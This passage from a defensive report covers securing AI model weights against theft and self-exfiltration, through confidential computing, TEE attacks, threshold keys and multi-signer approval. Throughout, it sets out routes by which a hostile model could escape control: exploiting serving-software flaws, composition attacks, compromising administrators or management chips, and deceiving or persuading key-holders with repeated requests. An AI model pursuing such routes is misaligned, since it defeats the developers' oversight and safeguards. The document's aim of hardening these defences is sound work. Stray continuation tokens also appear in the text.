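That delay is substantial, but much less disruptive than making researchers wait a day for a code change. Still, Jain and colleagues say it is why most models run without confidential computing today. The figure covers only inference on existing products, which don't meet the SL5 draft's requirements. In training, accelerators exchange far more data with one another, so encrypting their links could cause a longer delay.

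Models that run without this protection are quite exposed. Jain and colleagues cite an attack in which researchers reconstructed a model perfectly from the traffic between a host and its GPU. In another attack they cite, a machine that had no part in running the model copied the contents of GPU memory at high speed without interrupting the service.

Jain and colleagues propose a cheaper supplement, CloakLM, which scatters the weights across GPU memory and shuffles their order so that a raw copy is jumbled. In their tests on Llama and Qwen models, it ran at nearly normal speed. They say they aim to make theft harder, and don't claim to keep the weights secret. CloakLM gives no protection against an attacker who controls the software that runs the model, because that software has to track where all the weights are. The same would apply if the attacker were the model itself, having taken over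 its own serving software.

### What encryption does against the model itself

According to OPAQUE's chief platform officer, existing confidential AI products protect the customer from the model, while the Weight Custody Manifest protects the model from the customer. Neither protects the developer from the model, because in confidential computing the model is part of the workload that the hardware defends against everyone else.

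Encryption may help prevent self-exfiltration. Generating text doesn't give the model access to its weights as a file, so the danger comes from the programs it writes or operates. Whether encryption stops those programs depends on where they run.

If the model's tools run on a separate machine outside the protected area, encryption works as intended. A program that searched every disk and backup it could reach would find only encrypted copies, and it couldn't get the key, because the key server would reject its machine's attestation. If the tools run inside the confidential virtual machine that loaded the weights, encryption may not protect the weights, because everything there is already readable. So a developer has to keep the tools off the machines that hold the decrypted copy. Thiergart and colleagues do much the same by running AI-designed experiments outside the Weight Enclaves.

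A flaw in the serving software could undo this separation. If an unusual request could make the software run code that the model chose, the model would have a program inside the protected area. Attestation wouldn't reveal the flaw. As *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's technology, puts it, "Attestation proves what code was loaded, not that the code is correct." The machine would still be running the software that the company had approved.

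This is a good reason to keep the serving software small enough for people to check thoroughly. Publishing it may also help. Cohere plans to release its full serving software as open source so that independent auditors can confirm that it doesn't log, export or leak data. A hostile model could also study the published code for flaws, but a model that helps write such code would probably have seen it anyway.

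Training and research on a model's inner workings both require access to the decrypted weights. If an AI wrote the code for these jobs, that code would run inside the protected area and need to read all the weights. Hardware can't distinguish a legitimate training program from one that also prepares the weights for theft, so someone has to check the code for this before signing it.

Confidential computing can also hinder monitoring, because it hides a program from the machine's operator, who may be the one trying to catch a misbehaving model. NVIDIA's requirements include records of attestation and key release that leave out the prompts and responses. This protects customers' privacy, but rechecking answers for hidden weights requires a record of those prompts and responses. The Guillotine design also depends on a hypervisor that can read all of the model's memory, which ordinary confidential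 computing would block.

A company that runs its own cluster can avoid the conflict by placing its monitoring software inside the protected area, under its own keys. It would have to plan for this, because products designed for private cloud customers leave that software outside by default. The monitoring software would then also have access to readable weights, or at least run close to them, so it would need the same careful checking.

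If those conditions are met, encryption is most valuable after an escape, because the copied file would be useless on rented computers abroad. The model would also need the key or a readable copy from a working accelerator, which leaves the company far less to protect than every disk it owns.

### Approved operations that leak in combination

Signed code can still be misused. An AI workload consists of many small operations, such as multiplying two blocks of numbers, copying a block or sending a result to the host, and the host normally decides which comes next. Thiergart and colleagues warn that a compromised host could arrange approved operations, each harmless alone, into a sequence that carries confidential data out of the accelerator. They call this a composition attack and say that current products have no mechanism to prevent it.

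For a model with strong hacking skills, a composition attack may be more realistic than breaking a chip, because the host runs ordinary software with the usual flaws. In a well-designed system, taking over the host gives the model only encrypted data, but a composition attack would get the accelerator to release the data.

One of two possible remedies Thiergart and colleagues describe is to approve whole sequences of operations, with firmware on the accelerator checking that they arrive in the agreed order. Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, works this way and doesn't require trust in the host's processor. But the check has to be part of the accelerator's firmware, so a company depends on the manufacturer to provide it.

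The other remedy is to combine many small operations into a few large programs, called fused kernels, and allow only those to run. The company verifies that none of them can leak data, alone or in combination. The host then has few programs to rearrange. The company could do this without the manufacturer's help, but its engineers would have to write and verify much more complicated programs.

Either remedy should suit inference best, because a model performs nearly the same operations for every token. Research on a model's inner workings is harder to support, since a researcher may want to run an unusual, unapproved operation on one layer. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether the remedies are practical for such research, or for training and fine-tuning. Even a perfect version would let answers out, so the outbound rate cap would still be necessary.

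### Physical attacks on protected memory

In 2025 researchers published three cheap attacks on the processors that NVIDIA's system relies on. Each used an interposer, a device that sits between a memory module and its slot. Two of them, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked only on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. Researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix disclosed the third, TEE.fail, in October. It also worked on the newer DDR5.

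SecurityWeek reports that the TEE.fail device costs less than $1,000 in off-the-shelf parts. The researchers say, on a site quoted by The Hacker News (2025), that in some cases they could extract secret attestation keys from fully updated machines that still counted as trusted. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post, says that the attack took about 15 minutes. It also says that an Intel attestation the researchers forged passed verification at Intel's highest trust level, even though it was full of nonsensical measurements.

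This also affects NVIDIA's GPUs. Because the confidential virtual machine provides the evidence that the GPU is secure, someone with a stolen processor key can make an unprotected AI workload look protected. A key server that relied on this evidence would release the key to the weights.

WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail all exploit the same property of the memory encryption. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted result, as long as the key stays the same. An observer can therefore tell when data at an address repeats. An older Intel technology for consumer machines resisted such attacks because its encryption changed with every write. Restoring this variation in servers would require changing the processor hardware.

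The manufacturers have not promised a fix. Intel (2025) said that TEE.fail did not change its position that such physical attacks are out of scope. Its statement covers three recent generations of its server processors. According to SC Media, AMD doesn't intend to issue mitigations either. "Out of scope" means that the companies never claimed to protect against someone with a device inside the machine. That is a defensible position for a product, but a buyer who worries about such an attacker can't rely on the chip for protection.

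AMD's firmware now checks at start-up for a related class of attacks, in which two memory addresses secretly lead to the same physical location, and reports the result in the attestation. However, one attack used a cheap interposer for DDR4 memory to evade a start-up check of this kind.

*TEE Anchor* notes that these attacks require someone to install a device on the machine, so servers in closely guarded data centres are better protected. A model would need an accomplice to install it. Nobody may enter a Weight Enclave alone, and an unexplained fifteen minutes spent inside a server should attract attention.

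The guards protect only the company's own machines, though. An attacker could buy a genuine server of the same type, extract a key from it, and use that key to pass off a fake machine elsewhere as genuine. A company can deal with this by approving only the individual chips it has bought and installed, instead of accepting any genuine chip of the right model. It can also make the key server unreachable from outside. Both precautions are fairly cheap, and neither depends on the manufacturers changing their minds.

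### Attacks that need only software

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes an attack on AMD's EPYC Milan server processors that works through software alone, which makes it more worrying for self-exfiltration than the physical attacks. The researchers ran their own code on the security processor inside the chip and extracted the secret from which the chip derives its attestation keys. With that secret, an attacker could presumably sign as a fully updated chip while running something else, as the paper's title suggests.

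Milan dates from 2021, and the result doesn't show that the same attack works on newer processors. But a timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk lists other attacks, including CacheWarp in 2023, the first software attack to defeat one of SEV-SNP's main guarantees, and HyperTheft in 2024, which extracted model weights by observing encrypted memory. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* cites studies that found side channels in NVIDIA GPUs, weak isolation between users who share one, and ways to inject code.

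Researchers usually report such flaws so that manufacturers can fix them, and a company that buys new chips and updates them promptly avoids most known flaws. An isolated cluster gets updates more slowly, so a hostile model there might learn of a flaw from imported research papers before the company installs the fix.

### Management chips

Servers also contain small auxiliary computers with extensive control over the rest of the machine. A baseboard management controller lets technicians restart or repair a server remotely. A data processing unit handles network traffic and other routine work for the main processor. Someone with no access to the main processor could break into the server through either one.

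According to a CNN report carried by Scripps News, the security company Eclypsium showed in October 2026 that an attacker who controls the data processing unit on an NVIDIA platform could read and change code and data in the machine's memory. The researchers altered a model's weights so that it gave a much higher probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In another demonstration, a model told a user with chest pain to stay at home. The attack took less than a minute, and the user would have noticed nothing.

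Eclypsium tampered with the weights rather than stealing them, but anyone who can read the memory can also copy its contents. The attacker needs to be on a network that can reach the management chips, and certain security settings have to be off. NVIDIA said that the scenarios were not new to the industry and that strong memory access protections can block them. Two independent experts who reviewed the work for CNN found it credible. Both views can be right, since the attack seems to be a known type that succeeds when operators leave a protection off.

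But operators do leave protections off, and a model inside the cluster may be closer to the management network than any outside attacker. Last summer another researcher disclosed several flaws in management controllers that could give an intruder initial access. The natural countermeasure is a separate management network that no machine running the model's tools can reach. The key server could also require proof that the memory protections are on before it releases a key, so that the model could not run if someone forgot to enable them.

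A better solution would be an accelerator that controls access to its own memory, as the SL5 draft requires. It would block access from the management chips and the rest of the host. Until such accelerators are available, protection depends on many settings across thousands of servers.

### Stolen signing keys

The arrangement relies on signatures, so a thief could also target the signing keys, and the damage would depend on which key was compromised.

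Anyone who obtains a chip's attestation key can impersonate that chip, as in the TEE.fail attack. The key broker in the Weight Custody Manifest checks for revoked certificates, but revocation helps only after someone discovers the theft. If the company approves chips individually, it can at least limit the damage to the chips whose keys have leaked.

Theft of the manufacturer's firmware-signing key would be worse. The chip holds only the public half of the key, so an attacker can't get the private half by taking the chip apart. But someone who stole the private half from the manufacturer could sign firmware that every chip of that type would accept. Thiergart and colleagues note that firmware implements all the other protections, so whoever can change it can turn off the memory isolation, the attestation and the encrypted data paths.

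A faulty signature check can have the same effect without any theft. According to the Unmitigated Risk timeline, Google found in February 2025 that AMD processors used an insecure hash to check signatures on microcode, the lowest level of a processor's instructions, so an attacker could load malicious microcode despite the check.

AI companies can do little about the manufacturers' keys. *AMD SEV-SNP* says that users have to trust AMD to keep its root keys safe, to build chips without backdoors and to write sound firmware. AI companies could buy from several manufacturers, but each accelerator would still depend on its own manufacturer's keys.

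A company itself controls two keys, the one that signs its code for the enclave and the master key to the weights. A thief with the signing key could approve a program that reads the weights, and the program would pass every hardware check because its signature would be valid. A model could achieve the same thing without stealing the key by persuading an employee to sign such a program. The usual precaution is to keep both keys in dedicated hardware and split control over them so that nobody can use either one alone.

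## Splitting authority among several people

A company can split control over the use of a key, or any other sensitive action, in three ways that people often confuse. It can require two people to be in the room, require two approvals in a software system, or divide a cryptographic key so that no single person holds a working one. These methods differ mainly in who can get around them.

Software approvals are probably the easiest to set up. An employee files a request, a colleague approves it, and the system grants access. But the system's administrator can often defeat the rule alone, by adding a second account to the list of approvers, resetting a colleague's login or lowering the required number of approvals to one. A model that took over the administrator's account could make the same changes without having to persuade anyone. Anyone who can reach the protected files by another route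 doesn't need approval. For security-relevant code, RAND therefore wants no feature that forces a change through, no direct route to the files and no known flaw that would let someone skip the second approval.

The SL5 draft requires two people to be present in protected areas, which makes it harder for someone to fit a device inside a server or pocket a disk. The rule can fail if the two conspire or if one isn't paying attention. It doesn't stop commands that arrive over the network.

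A split key enforces joint approval through mathematics instead of relying on an administrator. In a threshold scheme, n people each hold a share of the key, any k of them can use it, and fewer than k cannot. An administrator who rewrites the list of approvers still doesn't have the other holders' shares. An attacker needs k dishonest holders or shares stolen from k devices, unless somebody kept a copy of the whole key from before the split. The scheme no longer protects the weights once the holders have decrypted them.

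### How Shamir's scheme works

The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard threshold scheme in 1979. When the rule requires two holders, the secret is the height of a straight line at x = 0, and each holder gets a different point elsewhere on the line. It takes two points to determine a line, so it takes two holders to recover the secret.

Suppose the secret is 11 and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. The arithmetic is modulo 17, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 17, so every number lies between 0 and 16. Whoever sets up the scheme picks a random slope, say 5, which gives the line

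f(x) = 11 + 5x (mod 17)

The first holder gets f(1) = 16. The second gets f(2), which is 21, or 4 modulo 17. The third gets f(3), which is 26, or 9 modulo 17.

If the holders of 16 and 4 cooperate, they can calculate that the line changes by 4 − 16 = −12 in one step, which is 5 modulo 17. Going back one step from x = 1 to x = 0 gives the secret, 16 − 5 = 11. The holders of 16 and 9 would find a change of −7 over two steps, which is 10 modulo 17, so they would also get a slope of 5 and a secret of 11.

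The holder of 16 learns nothing about the secret from that number alone. The secret could be 0 with a slope of 16, or 1 with a slope of 15, and so on up to 16 with a slope of 0. Exactly one slope fits each of the 17 possible secrets, and the slope was chosen at random from all 17 values, so every secret is still equally likely.

A real scheme uses a prime number large enough for a 256-bit key. To require three holders, it uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine. To require k holders, it uses a polynomial of degree k − 1. Most cryptography is safe only because nobody can do a certain calculation fast enough, and a superintelligence might find a shortcut. In this scheme, a single share doesn't contain the information needed to recover the key, so a superintelligence would still have to obtain k shares.

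### Signing without assembling the key

In the basic scheme, the holders combine their shares on one computer, which then has the whole key. A model that controlled that computer could copy the key the first time anyone used it legitimately, and would no longer need the holders.

Threshold signing avoids this. Each holder's device uses its own share to produce part of a signature, and the parts combine into one valid signature without anyone assembling the key. In the example above, the secret equals twice the first share minus the second, since 2 × 16 − 4 = 28, or 11 modulo 17. Suppose that "signing" the number 3 means multiplying it by the secret, which gives 33, or 16 modulo 17. The first holder calculates 2 × 16 × 3 = 96, or 11, and the second calculates −4 × 3 = −12, or 5. The two results add up to 16, the correct signature, and neither holder has disclosed a share.

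In this toy version, anyone could divide the partial results by 3 and work back to the shares. Real schemes replace the multiplication with an operation that nobody knows how to reverse in practice. The security of threshold signing therefore depends on a calculation being hard to reverse, as it does for ordinary digital signatures.

Companies that look after digital currency already use split keys. Ripple's *Security model* describes storing the complete key in a tamper-proof device or splitting it among several parties so that it never exists whole in one place. Silence Laboratories' *security model*, the documentation for a threshold signing product, states that the key stays hidden as long as fewer than the threshold number of parties collude. The product can also replace all the shares without changing the key, so a share stolen before the replacement should be useless alongside one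 stolen after it. However, the product has an export function that brings the key together in one place. Silence Laboratories recommends restricting this function, but an AI company using such a product would do best to remove it altogether. Both documents are vendors' descriptions of their own designs, not independent tests.

Threshold signing suits approvals and software updates. Decrypting the weights is harder to split among several people, because the accelerator needs the actual key. Once an approved chip has proved its identity through attestation, the holders can encrypt their shares so that only that chip can read them. The key is then reconstructed only inside that chip.

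### Which actions need signoff

Aschenbrenner's broader rule, which covers all code, would take a lot of staff time. If a company ran 1,000 new programs a day and two people spent ten minutes each reviewing every one, the reviews would take 333 hours a day, the work of more than 40 full-time employees. It makes more sense to require signoff only for the few actions that could let the weights out.

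| Action | What a wrongful approval could allow |
|---|---|
| Exporting or decrypting weights | A usable copy outside the enclave |
| Changing the outbound rate cap | Theft of a 2 TB model in hours instead of months |
| Signing code for the enclave | A program that reads the weights and passes every hardware check |
| Admitting new hardware | A machine under someone else's control that can obtain the key |
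| Changing the list of approvers | Any of the above |

Changing the list of approvers needs a rule at least as strict as the rule for any action they approve. If an export required four signatures but two people could replace the approvers, those two could in effect authorize an export. The same applies to changing the number of signatures required.

Actions that only make the system safer should need approval from fewer people. Guillotine follows this principle, and a company could go further by letting any one security officer lower the rate cap or cut the link. This would partly address NIST's concern that waiting for a second person's authorisation can be dangerous when public safety requires an immediate response.

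### One export request from submission to execution

Suppose an engineer wants to run a model in a second enclave, so someone has to carry a copy of the weights there on a disk. The following procedure combines the split keys described above with requirements from RAND, Thiergart and colleagues, and Anthropic.

The engineer logs in with a physical security key and submits a request. The request identifies the exact version of the weights by its fingerprint and gives the destination, the number of copies, the reason and an expiry time. The system blocks the engineer from approving the request.

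Security staff then review the request. RAND wants this review before any sensitive action, even if it causes a significant delay. The reviewers could phone the manager of the second enclave, using a number they already have and not one in the request, to ask whether anyone there expects the disk.

Next, the request goes to the approvers. RAND requires several people to approve each full copy of the weights, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer. For any operation on the weights, Thiergart and colleagues require at least one custodian, a person with the highest of the draft's five levels of vetting. Each approver reads the request on a separate device and signs that exact text. If someone later changed "one copy" to "two copies", the signatures would no longer match.

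A hardware module inside the first enclave checks the signatures, the expiry time and whether anyone has used the approval before. It then releases one copy that only the approved chips in the second enclave can decrypt, so the engineer never has a readable file.

Two people collect the disk, note its serial number and hand it to the courier. The permission expires once the second enclave confirms that the disk has arrived. The log records the request, the signatures, the serial number and the times. Administrators can add to it but not edit it. It should also include refused requests, because a run of them could be the first sign that someone, or a model using someone's account, is probing the system.

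### How many signers are enough

Suppose a request should be refused, and each of five signers wrongly approves it with probability 0.1, independently of the others. Under a 3-of-5 rule, it gets through if at least three of them make the mistake:

P = 10(0.1)³(0.9)² + 5(0.1)⁴(0.9) + (0.1)⁵ ≈ 0.0086

That is about 0.9%, compared with 10% for a single signer. The table also shows how often a legitimate request would stall if each signer had a 10% chance of being unavailable.

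| Rule | Bad request gets through | Good request stalls |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2 | 1% | 19% |
| 2 of 3 | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

A 3-of-5 rule is hardly better than two mandatory signers at stopping bad requests. Its main advantage is that good requests stall far less often.

The 0.9% figure applies when all five signers consider the request, so that someone refused by one can ask the others. If the system picked three signers and rejected the request if any of them refused, only 0.1% of bad requests would succeed. Repeated attempts matter even more, because 100 bad requests at 0.9% each would have a 58% chance of at least one success. The system therefore has to limit how often anyone can try again.

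The 10% error rate is only an illustration, and the result depends heavily on it. If each signer were wrong 30% of the time, a 3-of-5 rule would let through 16% of bad requests. The signers' errors may also not be independent, because one convincing lie could mislead them all.

### Delay and lost keys

Collecting signatures takes time. If signers' reply times follow an exponential distribution (a standard model of waiting times) with an average of four hours, a 3-of-5 rule takes about three hours on average, two mandatory signers take six, and a 5-of-5 rule takes nine. The 3-of-5 rule is the fastest because approval doesn't depend on the two slowest signers. These times would be longer if signers were asleep or on holiday.

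Holders can also lose their shares. In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research had to repeat an election because one of its three trustees had irretrievably lost his part of the key, and decrypting the votes required all three parts. For the new election, the association changed the rule so that any two of the three parts would be enough.

If each holder had a 2% chance of losing a share in a given year, the chance of losing the key that year would be about 10% under a 5-of-5 rule and about one in 13,000 under a 3-of-5 rule. Both figures assume that the losses are independent. Holders who keep their shares in the same building could lose them all in one fire.

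An AI company that loses the key could lose every encrypted copy of a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. Keeping a spare key in a safe would reduce that risk, but anyone who could open the safe could bypass the signoff rule. At its highest security level, RAND rules out any alternative way to retrieve the keys, so a company following its advice would have to rely on having enough key holders and replacing lost shares promptly.

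### What the standards ask for

NIST's catalogue of security controls includes a dual-authorisation rule, which Thiergart and colleagues adopt in the SL5 draft. The rule requires two authorised people to approve any action on a list set by the organisation. NIST also suggests rotating the approvers to make collusion harder.

Under the draft, companies should concentrate on operations involving the most capable models and the keys that protect them. Thiergart and colleagues consider dual authorisation particularly important because private companies can't vet their staff as thoroughly as a government can. They require weight operations to involve custodians who are interviewed, rechecked every 13 months and restricted in what they may do after leaving the company.

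A company can meet the requirement with either a split key or a software approval system. The software is much weaker against a model with strong hacking skills, because one compromised administrator can be enough to defeat it. A later version of the draft might reasonably require split keys for exporting weights and for changing the approvers.

RAND also limits how many people can make requests. At SL3, no more than 20 people may be able to copy the weights, and no more than 50 may work with them directly on an isolated network. Some of the experts RAND consulted thought the weights couldn't be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical.

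### Anthropic's two-party access

Anthropic had a working two-person signoff system for access to model weights by May 2025. An employee who needs access has to use a physical security key, give a justification and get a second person's authorisation at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. Anthropic says the aim is to make it less likely that one compromised account exposes the weights.

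Anthropic also requires extra reviews for some changes to its most sensitive code. It uses Claude to help review routine changes, mostly in less sensitive files. That may be a sensible way to save time, but a review by Claude shouldn't count towards the two approvals if they are meant to guard against Claude.

The report doesn't say whether mathematics or only software enforces the second approval. It says Anthropic was still working to reduce exceptions to its controls and ways of bypassing them. When Anthropic announced the same measures, it said it would keep improving its defences against more sophisticated insiders.

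Anthropic's security policy at the time defined a sophisticated insider as someone who has persistent access to systems that process the weights, or who can request time-limited access. The policy put such insiders out of scope. The definition seems to cover everyone entitled to use the two-party system, so Anthropic had built a control for these people without promising that it would stop them.

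### Who counts as an insider

Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued there that the policy had a larger gap. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run Claude in their own data centres. An executive at one of them could order a team to take the weights from a server, and the team would never have to submit a request to Anthropic. Since the policy promised protection against corporate espionage teams, Habryka thought Anthropic was probably violating it.

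Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the same protections applied in all the cloud environments. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, said Habryka's scenario was excluded because the policy no longer covered sophisticated insiders.

Habryka objected that almost nobody would call another company's employees insiders. He estimated that Karnofsky's reading would cover 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas he and others had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at the partner companies had authorised access to the weights. He had understood the definition to mean people with that access, didn't know why the policy was worded differently, and said he would push for a clearer version.

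They also disagreed about the risk itself. Karnofsky doubted that executives would approve such a theft, at least with the AI of the time. Habryka put the chance that one of the three companies would think an attempt worthwhile within a year at only about 6%, but said the policy should still hold as written. Another commenter pointed out that Amazon's servers are designed so that no operator, however senior, can read customers' data, and that an outside review had found no gaps. Habryka answered that people with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of breaking its security. The TEE.fail attack partly supports his answer, although it broke Intel's and AMD's protections, not Amazon's.

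Habryka seems right that the policy was badly worded, and his example shows that approval systems in general control only the people who have to go through them. A commenter in the same discussion made a point that may matter more for self-exfiltration: criminals typically get in by hacking an insider and using that person's access, and a model could do the same.

### The nuclear two-person rule

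The best-known precedent is the American rule that nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon. It requires at least two authorised people to be present, each able to recognise an incorrect or unauthorised step. In the underground launch centres for Minuteman missiles, two officers must turn their switches together, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both.

No unauthorised American nuclear launch is known to have happened. That is encouraging, but nobody knows how many people would have tried one without the two-person rule. Launch crews have broken related safety rules. In 2013, Air Force officials acknowledged that launch officers had twice that year left a protective blast door open while one of the two crew members slept. Crew members may take turns sleeping, but only with the door closed.

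A worse failure happened in August 2007, when airmen in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six cruise missiles with nuclear warheads onto a bomber, which flew them to Louisiana. For about 36 hours, nobody realised the warheads were missing. Several people should have checked the missiles before take-off. One officer looked only at those under one wing, which happened to be the unarmed ones. Having more people check doesn't help much if each assumes someone else already has.

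Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, claimed that for years the Air Force set the missiles' lock codes to eight zeros so that the locks wouldn't slow down a launch. The Air Force has denied it. If Blair was right, an inspection that checked only whether the locks were installed would have missed the problem.

The rule also applies only to the people who carry out a launch, and the president can order one alone. An AI company could have a similar weakness if its chief executive can tell the approvers what to sign. RAND requires an executive among the approvers, which gives that person a veto, but the other signatures add little if they come from the executive's subordinates.

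Nuclear crews also have an easier task in one respect, because they follow a fixed checklist. Someone who signs code for a Weight Enclave has to judge a new program each time, and may not recognise an incorrect step. A company could measure its signers' error rate by occasionally submitting bad requests of its own and counting how many they approve, then use that rate to replace the assumed 10%. RAND already recommends occasional integrity tests of employees at its fourth security level.

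## Whether the approvers can be deceived or persuaded

A signoff rule can fail without anyone stealing a key. The model might persuade the signers to release the weights knowingly, or deceive them into approving something that looks harmless, such as a software update with a hidden program for copying the weights. Some cases would combine the two. For example, signers might knowingly send the weights to another site because of a false report that the first site was under attack.

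Requiring several signers helps more against persuasion than against deception. A request to break the rules reveals the attempt, and anyone who refuses can report it. If the model had a 20% chance of persuading each of three signers, and the first to refuse raised the alarm, it would persuade all three only 0.8% of the time. The rule helps in the same way against bribery and blackmail, which also have to work on several people.

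Deception gives less warning than persuasion. A signer who rejects a misleading request may assume that an engineer made a mistake, and the other signers are probably reading the same misleading text.

### One lie for every signer

In the earlier example, a 3-of-5 rule let through about 0.9% of bad requests when each signer had an independent 10% error rate. Now suppose there is also a 5% chance that a single argument fools everyone:

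P = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0086 ≈ 0.058

The failure rate rises from 0.9% to about 5.8%, and extra signers hardly reduce it.

| Rule | Independent errors only | With a 5% chance that one lie fools everyone |
|---|---|---|
| One signer | 10% | 14.5% |
| 2 of 2 | 1% | 6% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 5.8% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 5% |

The shared error also makes repeated attempts likely to succeed much sooner. With independent errors alone, 100 bad requests had a 58% chance of at least one success, but with the shared error included, 12 are enough for an even chance, provided that each one contains a new lie. A model could spread 12 requests over a year, so a weekly limit might not stop it.

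The 5% is only an illustration. The real figure for trained key-holders is hard to estimate, but a large theft in 2025 shows that it isn't zero.

### The Bybit theft

In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. The exchange kept the money in a wallet that needed approval from at least three people. According to NCC Group's *In depth technical analysis of the Bybit hack*, the signers saw what looked like a routine internal transfer, but the request they approved gave the thieves control of the wallet.

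*The $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025), published by the security company Trail of Bits on the day of the theft, suggested that the thieves had compromised several signers' devices. Investigators later traced the false display to a developer's computer at Safe, the company that supplied the wallet software, according to The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine*. The thieves could therefore mislead all the signers through one supplier.

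The approvals were genuine and came from the right people, so a split key would not have helped. The export procedure described earlier, in which each approver reads the request on a separate device, would have the same weakness if all the devices ran the same software. US authorities blamed the theft on North Korean state hackers. A model with similar skills might try to tamper with a company's approval software, and inside an isolated cluster it could be closer to that software than any outsider.

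The Bybit signers could also have checked the transaction on their hardware devices, but an expert quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* says they approved it without verifying the full details there.

### Approving without reading

Signers have understandable reasons to skip checking requests. If a signer handles 1,000 requests a year and only one is bad, approving everything unread is the right decision 99.9% of the time. The signer gets quick thanks for each approval and complaints about each delay. After a few months, even a careful person may hardly be reading the requests.

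This approval fatigue can undo much of the benefit of having several signers, even when they haven't all been told the same lie. Planting test requests would measure the signers' errors and help keep them alert. In the example above, ten tests a year would make bad requests about ten times as common, and the signers would know that someone was counting their errors.

Even an alert signer may not be able to check a request fully. A signer with ten minutes to check a 5,000-line program would have to read about eight lines a second, and so would mostly be trusting whoever wrote or tested it. A company could ask signers to confirm something narrower, such as that two named engineers had tested this exact version, but the protection would then depend on those engineers.

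### The AI-box experiments

The best-known evidence on persuasion comes from a role-playing game. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, was arguing with people who thought they could safely keep a superintelligence in a sealed computer and talk to it through text. He offered to play the AI while a sceptic played the gatekeeper, who could let it out. Yudkowsky would pay the gatekeeper $10 in the first game and $20 in the second for refusing for at least two hours, but both gatekeepers let him out.

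Nobody outside the games knows how Yudkowsky won, because the players may disclose only the result unless both agree to say more. His reason for the rule is that sceptics who read the conversation would say the argument wouldn't have worked on them. He may be right, but the secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the gatekeeper was really persuaded or whether the same argument would work on a trained guard.

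He later played three more games for more money, which he recounts in *Shut up and do the impossible!*. He won the first, lost the other two and then stopped. The higher stakes may have made the gatekeepers more determined to refuse.

Other people have since played the game. Tuxedage, in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, calls it "a lot easier than most people assume". *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* gives the losing side's account. People are more likely to write about an unusual game than a dull one, so such reports don't show how often gatekeepers give in.

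The rules also remove most of the protections that a signoff system would have. The gatekeeper decides alone, has to keep talking and may not consult friends. If the gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the game skips ahead a week. But the AI player is only human and can't offer real bribes. The player also can't win by trickery, because the gatekeeper has to release the AI knowingly, so the game tests persuasion and provides little evidence about deception.

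Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". They show that some people who felt sure they would refuse gave in to a human within hours, which is a good reason not to rely on one confident guard. He also suggested a version in which the AI would have to convince all or a majority of a committee. That would be much closer to multi-party authorisation, but he said he didn't have time to run it.

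### What the persuasion studies measured

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides more systematic evidence from four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted for a median of 14 minutes with an AI or a human arguing for it, and then rated their agreement again. Nobody told them which kind of partner they had.

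The best human persuaders could win up to £1,000, and the debaters helped choose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The AI still did better than every human group. The table gives the average shift in percentage points, compared with a chat about something unrelated.

| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
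| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for professional canvassers.

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. This suggests that limiting how much text a model can send to signers would be a simple precaution. But a model that can match coached debating champions in short messages would still be very persuasive.

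Unlike key-holders, the participants were volunteers with little to lose, and nobody had warned them that their partner might be hostile. Moving someone 13 points on a policy question is very different from persuading them to break a rule when doing so could end their career. A key-holder would also have colleagues to consult.

However, some of the differences favour the model. The participants talked to a stranger for 15 minutes, whereas employees may work with the same model for months, and the researchers note that messages within existing relationships can be unusually effective. If a model can find the few signers who already partly agree with it, it also doesn't need to persuade the average one.

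The most worrying result for signoff is that participants' sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). Inaccurate claims were also about as persuasive as accurate ones. Signers would have more time and better ways to check a claim than the participants did, but a rule that relies on them to notice when something feels wrong looks weak.

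### Keeping the signers apart

Choosing signers who never talk to the model limits persuasion, because the model can't flatter them, learn what they care about or wear them down over months. Its arguments can still reach them through the engineer who makes the request. An honest engineer whom the model has convinced may persuade the signers more effectively than the model could, because they know and trust the engineer.

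This remedy also leaves approval to people with less expertise. In a company where the model does much of the research, the people who never use it will probably understand the requests least. They could judge whether an export should go to a known enclave but would struggle to judge new code.

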